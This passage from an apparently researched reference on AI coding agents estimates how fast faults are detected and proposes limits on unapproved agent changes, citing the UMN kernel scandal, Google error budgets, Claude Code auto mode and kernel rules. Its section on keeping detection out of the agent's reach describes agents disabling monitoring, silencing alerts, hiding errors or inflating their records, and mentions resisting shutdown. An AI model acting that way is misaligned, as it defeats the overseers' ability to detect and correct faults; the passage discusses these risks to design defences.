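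By then developers had to check everything, and the re-review covered 435 commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 developers took part, and they reverted 37 patches (TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*). The kernel's figures had counted those 37 patches as acceptable until the re-review.

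The researchers first defended the experiment, saying that it had harmed no users, had led them to fix three real bugs, and had an exemption from the university's ethics board. They later apologised for wasting the Linux community's reviewing effort "without its knowledge or permission" (Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). The Linux Foundation demanded that future ethics reviews normally ensure that the people being tested have consented (Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*).

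In the same LWN discussion, one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that a senior person authorises those tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. A company could plant faults on the same basis. Reviewers would agree in advance that some changes may contain planted faults, without knowing which, and someone with authority would keep the list and stop any planted fault before release.

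The experiment was also too small to measure detection. Even if reviewers had caught all three patches, a true detection rate as low as 37% would have produced that result about 5% of the time. The experiment damaged reviewers' trust, too. One kernel developer, Guenter Roeck, told the researchers that it had made him much less inclined to accept small fixes from strangers.

### Estimating unseen faults from two searches

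Another method needs no planted faults. Two people or tools search the same code independently, and the overlap between the faults they find indicates how many both probably missed.

Let the first search find a defects, the second b, and let m be the number that both find. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first one's defects as of all N defects in the code:

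m/a = b/N, so N = a × b / m

Suppose the first search finds 40 defects, the second finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first one's defects, so its 30 should be about half of the total, which makes N = 60. The two lists contain 50 different defects, leaving about ten that neither search found.

The formula is sensitive to several errors:

- **Shared blind spots:** If the code contains 30 further defects that neither search could ever find, the lists stay the same and the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 90.
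- **Different specialities:** A fuzzer that finds crashes and a reviewer who finds mistakes in business rules may have little overlap. With only five shared defects, the estimate would be 240, even if there were far fewer.
- **False alarms:** Ten false reports in each list, with none in common, would raise the estimate from 60 to 100.

An estimate from two AI reviewers with similar training is best treated as a minimum, because they may overlook the same defects. Before making the estimate, people should confirm the reports and check which ones describe the same defect. Severe defects need a separate estimate, which will often be rough because there are few of them. If two searches find only two severe defects in common, one more shared defect would reduce the estimate by a third.

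### Reporting the slowest cases

A high enough percentile would have exposed the difference between Project A and Project B. A team should publish the 99th percentile and the slowest case as well as the mean, with separate figures for severe defects. Even these figures can miss the slowest cases when the sample is small. A random sample of 100 defects has about a 37% chance of including none from the slowest 1%.

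The percentiles should also include defects that are still open. If ten of 100 known defects are still open after 200 days, the team should report the 95th percentile as "more than 200 days", however quickly it fixed the other 90.

### Keeping detection out of the agent's reach

None of these calculations helps if an agent can delete the evidence. The researcher quoted by EconoTimes warned that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. A company can run its monitoring under a separate account, so that agents can add records but can't delete them, silence alerts or change the rules. It can also require a person to approve any change that removes a test or a monitoring connection.

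The monitoring system should raise an alarm when it stops receiving data, because missing data otherwise looks the same as an absence of problems. For example, a separate machine could send a harmless test alert every hour and notify a person if the alert did not reach the security team. If an agent switched off all alerts, someone would then know within about an hour, without relying on the agent to report it.

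A test alert shows only that the alert system works. The test would pass every hour even while the agent left due dates blank without logging an error. To catch that fault, the company would need to check the invoices directly, using a program the agent cannot edit.

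## How should detection speed and reversibility limit what agents may do alone?

An AI agent can safely make many changes without approval if people notice its mistakes quickly and can undo them completely. It should make far fewer without approval if mistakes stay hidden for months. If one mistake could cause a permanent loss that the company can't bear, someone should approve each change in advance. Several companies already apply parts of this idea, but none seems to have published a numerical rule that combines detection time, rollback time and irreversible harm.

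### A formula for the permitted rate

The rule below is this reference's own synthesis. The expected loss from one unapproved change, L, is:

L = p × [h × N × (D + R) + K]

- **p** is the chance that the change contains a fault.
- **h** is the harm the fault causes per exposed system per hour.
- **N** is the number of exposed systems.
- **D** is the detection time in hours, counted here from the moment the change goes live.
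- **R** is the time to rollback in hours.
- **K** is the irreversible loss, which remains after the rollback.

If a company accepts an average loss of B per month, it can permit B/L unapproved changes per month.

The table applies the rule to three kinds of change, with a budget of $10,000 a month. The inputs are invented, but the 4% fault rate is close to the 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests that needed a confirmed fix within 30 days.

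| | Web page behind a feature flag | Release of a widely used library | Data migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault probability (p) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Harm per system per hour (h) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $500 |
| Systems exposed (N) | 1,000 users | 100,000 installations | 1 database |
| Detection time (D) | 2 hours | 30 days | 1 day |
| Time to rollback (R) | 6 minutes | 10 days | 8 hours |
| Irreversible loss (K) | $0 | $40,000 | $2 million |
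| Loss if the change is faulty | $210 | $1 million | About $2 million |
| Expected loss per change (L) | $8.40 | $40,000 | About $80,600 |
| Permitted rate | 1,190 a month | One every 4 months | One every 8 months |
| Permitted rate if detection takes half as long | 2,270 a month | One every 2.6 months | One every 8 months |

Faster detection nearly doubles the limit for the web page but barely changes it for the migration, because the irreversible loss makes up 99% of the total there.

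The budget covers all kinds of change combined. If agents make 600 page changes in a month, they use about $5,000 of it, and the rest allows only one library release every eight months.

The formula should use the mean detection time. A company that used the kernel's median defect lifetime of 0.7 years instead of the mean of 2.1 years would permit up to three times as many changes as it should.

Losses can cluster even when the averages are right. If faults in the 1,190 page changes are independent, about 48 changes are faulty in a typical month. But an agent may repeat the same mistake in every change. If there is a 4% chance of this each month, the average monthly loss is still $10,000, but about one month in 25 costs $250,000 and the others cost nothing.

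### How many undetected faults build up?

A limit on losses per change does not show how many defects are accumulating in the code. If defects enter at a steady rate, the number of undetected ones settles at the arrival rate multiplied by the mean detection latency, a result called Little's law. For example, if 100 defects enter every month and each goes unnoticed for exactly ten months, the code contains the last ten months' undetected defects, or 1,000 in all. If latencies vary but average ten months, the total still averages 1,000.

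With the kernel's mean lifetime of 2.1 years, 100 new defects a month lead to a stock of about 2,500 unfixed defects. Some of these would already be known, because the lifetime includes the time taken to repair them. If agents increase output fivefold and the fault rate per change stays the same, the stock grows towards 12,600. To keep it at 2,500, people would have to cut the mean lifetime to about five months.

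AI bug finders might come close to that if repairs keep up. In the earlier invented mixture of 100 defects, a yearly search that finds half of the remaining defects would cut the mean latency from two years to about seven months.

The stock takes years to reach its new level, and early reports can be misleading. If latencies follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.1 years, then six months after output grows fivefold, 500 defects enter the code each month but people recognise only about 185. After a year they recognise about 250 a month, and the stock has grown to 6,300. A manager who compared defect reports with output would conclude that the code had become better, because reports had risen only 2.5-fold while output had risen fivefold.

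### Is the change still reversible when someone notices the fault?

A faulty change is reversible in practice only if people detect the fault within the rollback window. A company can test this by measuring the share of faults in similar past changes that people detected before the window closed.

In Qu's kernel data, 43% of the defects found took more than a year to fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation, developers should try to resolve a regression from the past twelve months before the current development cycle ends, but they have more freedom to leave it for the next cycle if the change that caused it is more than a year old. The 43% covers all kinds of defects, not only regressions, but it suggests that a one-year rollback window would close too soon for many of them.

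Backups can give a similar false sense of security. Suppose that a company keeps them for 30 days, and that a faulty migration corrupts records in a way that takes 60 days on average to notice. If the chance of noticing is the same every day, people notice only 39% of such faults within 30 days. By the time they notice the other 61%, no clean backup is left. The company should therefore add to K 61% of the cost of losing the data, even though it has a backup on the day of the migration.

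Agents also shorten the window for rollback by making more changes. If dozens of changes follow a faulty one, returning to the old version could also remove security patches. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google uses AI to keep its services running, calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". It recommends feature flags that turn off only the faulty part, and AI tools that quickly write a repair. Only the flags keep the faulty change reversible after others have followed it.

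### Google's error budgets

Google has long limited a service's releases based on its measured failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the service first gets a reliability target, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, and developers may release new versions while some of it is left.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an online game. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. If it has failed more than that over the past four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and address its root cause.

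An error budget is similar to B in the formula, but the team doesn't have to estimate fault rates or detection times in advance. Slow detection or rollback uses up the budget sooner. Google Cloud reports that a Google infrastructure team counts the damage in "Bad Customer Minutes". This measure is close to N × (D + R).

However, an error budget covers only the failures that monitoring counts. The invoicing company's server would have recorded every invoice with a wrong due date as a successful request. Thurgood's policy partly allows for such gaps by requiring the team to work on reliability when uncounted errors would have exhausted the budget, but only after someone finds those errors.

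The budget also does not distinguish between failures of different severity. Google compares a contacts program that sometimes fails to display profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Both could produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it appropriate to shut down the whole service for the leak. In the formula, K is large for the leak and zero for the missing pictures.

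Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes build up and almost inevitably lead to a series of broken releases afterwards. Agents that write 500 changes a day would have 7,000 waiting after two weeks. Google suggests slowing releases before the budget runs out, which would keep the backlog smaller. A company could also have its agents write tests or fix old defects until releases resume.

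### Agents that earn more freedom

Google uses a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4 for agents that respond to failures in its live systems. At level 2, an agent can investigate a problem and prepare a response that a person must approve. At level 3, it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations. Level 4 would let it handle whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones. Google's main agent of this kind, AI Operator, works at level 3 for minor incidents and level 2 for critical operations.

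Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that an agent moves up a level only after sustained success on incidents for which human experts have verified the correct response. Even an agent at level 3 does not always act alone. A separate control system checks each action against current conditions, such as the remaining error budget, other releases in progress and the time of day. Taking one group of servers out of service may normally be safe but risky when regional traffic is at its peak. If the risk is too high, a person must approve the action. The control system also limits how fast agents can act, and engineers can stop all of them with a "Red Button".

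This is the closest published match to a limit based on both an agent's record and the possible harm. It is harder to apply to agents that write code, because their mistakes take longer to surface. AI Operator can check after a set waiting period whether an alert has cleared, while a coding agent's faulty change may look successful for years.

Suppose an agent has made 300 changes and nobody has found a fault in any of them. By a standard statistical rule, a company can be 95% confident that the rate of visible faults is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). But if the company checks each change after 30 days, only about 11% of the faults in the invented mixture will have surfaced, so the true fault rate could be as high as 9%. A new model would also need its own record, since it may make different mistakes from its predecessor.

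### Permission settings in coding agents

Coding tools usually control individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users could previously approve each action, confine the agent to an isolated environment or turn off all permission prompts. Approving each action was the default, but over time people stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

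Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

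Anthropic compared auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose customer data is at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is large, and the decline during a session is consistent with ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts.

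The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent attempted 100 such commands in a month, 11 would get past the classifier and about 86 would get past a typical tester. If each could destroy $2 million worth of data, neither result would be acceptable.

The experiment also does not show how well the classifier would catch an ordinary programming mistake. If a user asks for a data migration, the command to run it may look legitimate even though the code corrupts every tenth record. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

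### How many of agents' actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, but this is an upper limit because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

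The 0.8% figure probably understates the share of irreversible actions in coding work, because Claude judged each action separately. An edit to a file looks reversible when the agent makes it, even if people discover the fault after the rollback window has closed. Even at 0.8%, a task with 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average, though they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task.

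The same research found that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because they switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction.

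### Rules for kernel patches and Microsoft's models

The Linux kernel's rules give agents much less freedom. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code in it. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by:" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code. An AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state clearly what it could not test, but it must never send anything itself. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that Sasha Levin added the guidance in December 2025, after developers reached a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit.

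These rules also serve legal purposes, but the formula supports them. The kernel runs on an enormous number of devices, its defects last two years on average, and a fix can take months to reach older releases. N, D and R are all large, so the permitted rate of unapproved changes would be close to zero even if the fault rate were low.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Both bans would help keep the formula's inputs low, since hidden reasoning could increase D and resistance to shutdown could increase R. But a model could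 follow both rules and still delete a database by mistake, so a company would need separate limits on what the model may change.

### The case for approval by reversibility

The main argument for requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo is that people have limited attention. If agents produce 1,000 changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, a company needs 250 hours of review a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If only 20 of those changes are hard to undo, spending an hour on each takes 20 hours. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ensure that people can monitor agents and intervene.

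This approach depends on identifying the dangerous changes correctly, which is difficult when actions that are harmless alone cause damage together. An Amazon outage in October 2025, which paddo describes, began when two copies of the same automatic program worked on internet address records at once. One was delayed and applied an outdated plan. The other, which had already applied a newer plan, then ran its routine cleanup and deleted the record that had just gone live. An important database service was down for nearly three hours. A check of either action on its own could easily have classified it as safe.

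### The case for reviewing every change

Review happens before a change can do harm, so it can help even when nobody has classified the change correctly or would notice its fault in time. It also gives at least one person some understanding of the code, which could make later failures easier to recognise. Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines changed sooner in projects with less review, which is weak evidence for this argument.

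However, a review that costs $100 and catches half of all faults pays for itself only if the expected loss from a change exceeds $200. The library release and the data migration in the table meet that condition, but the web page, with an expected loss of $8.40, does not. A quicker review would cost less but probably catch fewer faults.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that people cannot keep reviewing every line if the volume of code grows four- to tenfold. They expect reviewers to tire and approve changes without really checking them. Some companies already review less. paddo reports that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% among 22,000 developers, citing data from the analytics firm Faros AI.

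A good review does not guarantee that code will work well in live systems either. In a June 2026 survey by the monitoring company New Relic, also cited by paddo, 94% of 200 engineering leaders rated AI-generated code better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents in live systems traceable to AI-generated code. The survey did not follow individual changes, and more code would cause more incidents even if its quality stayed the same.

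One compromise is to review an agent's plan before it writes the code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to approve designs, goals and safety requirements, while a separate AI agent writes the tests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people examine plans more closely, although plans may also leave more room for disagreement.

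### The case for limits based on the agent's record

If a company bases each agent's limit on that agent's record, agents that make fewer mistakes get more freedom, and the company can lower the limit when an agent's results get worse. It can also replace guesses about p with its own data.

But an agent's record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 would destroy a database, an agent has about a 90% chance of making 1,000 changes without doing so. Agents or their managers could also improve the record without improving the code. A good record is therefore a reason to permit more changes like those the agent has already made, as long as the possible loss from each is small, but not a good reason to let the agent start deleting live data without approval.

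The three approaches work best together. Teams can use reversibility to decide which changes need approval, use the record to set the rate for the rest, and have reviewers examine a random sample of changes made without approval to check whether the limits are right.

### Which inputs are unknown?

A company can measure some of the formula's inputs much better than others:

| Input | Available evidence | What remains unknown |
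|---|---|---|
| Fault probability (p) | Confirmed fixes and results of planted faults | Faults nobody has noticed |
| Harm per system per hour (h) | Lost sales, complaints and support costs | Harm that users do not report |
| Systems exposed (N) | Traffic and installation counts | Copies, and other programs that depend on the code |
| Detection time (D) | Dates of first reports | How long hidden faults will last |
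| Time to rollback (R) | Practice rollbacks and past incidents | Delays when many systems fail at once |
| Irreversible loss (K) | Past losses and the value of the data | Losses larger than any so far |

A company can practise rollbacks whenever it likes, so time to rollback is the easiest measure to improve and verify. Irreversible loss is the hardest to estimate, because the company may never have experienced its worst case.

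Errors in different inputs compound. If the fault probability and the detection time for the library release are both twice what the company estimated, the expected loss rises from $40,000 to about $138,000. A company should therefore begin with pessimistic estimates and a low limit. If actual losses exceed the budget, it should cut the limit immediately and find out which estimate was wrong. Losses below the budget are weaker evidence, because some faults may not have surfaced yet.

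### When a rate limit is not enough

A rate limit controls the average loss over many changes. A company should require approval for each change, however few there are, in any of these cases:

- **One fault could cost more than the company can bear.** A permitted rate of one migration every eight months is no comfort to a company that a $2 million loss would bankrupt.
- **People would probably notice the fault too late to undo it.** This applies to many security changes and to silent changes in stored data.
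- **The change affects monitoring, backups or permissions.** A fault there could slow the detection or rollback of every other fault.
- **The company cannot put a credible upper limit on the loss.** This is likely when an agent gets access to a new system or takes on a new kind of task.

Approval helps only if the person giving it can recognise the danger. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approvers caught faulty migrations at the same rate, the expected loss per migration would fall only from about $80,600 to $69,700. Google requires its agents' tools to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. With a dry run on a copy of the database, an approver could see how many records a migration would alter and compare some of them before and after.

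Redesigning a change can reduce the risk much more. If keeping the old due-date column for a year cut the invoicing company's irreversible loss from $2 million to $20,000, the expected loss would fall to $1,440 and the budget would allow about seven such migrations a month. A person would then need to approve only the final step, deleting the old column.
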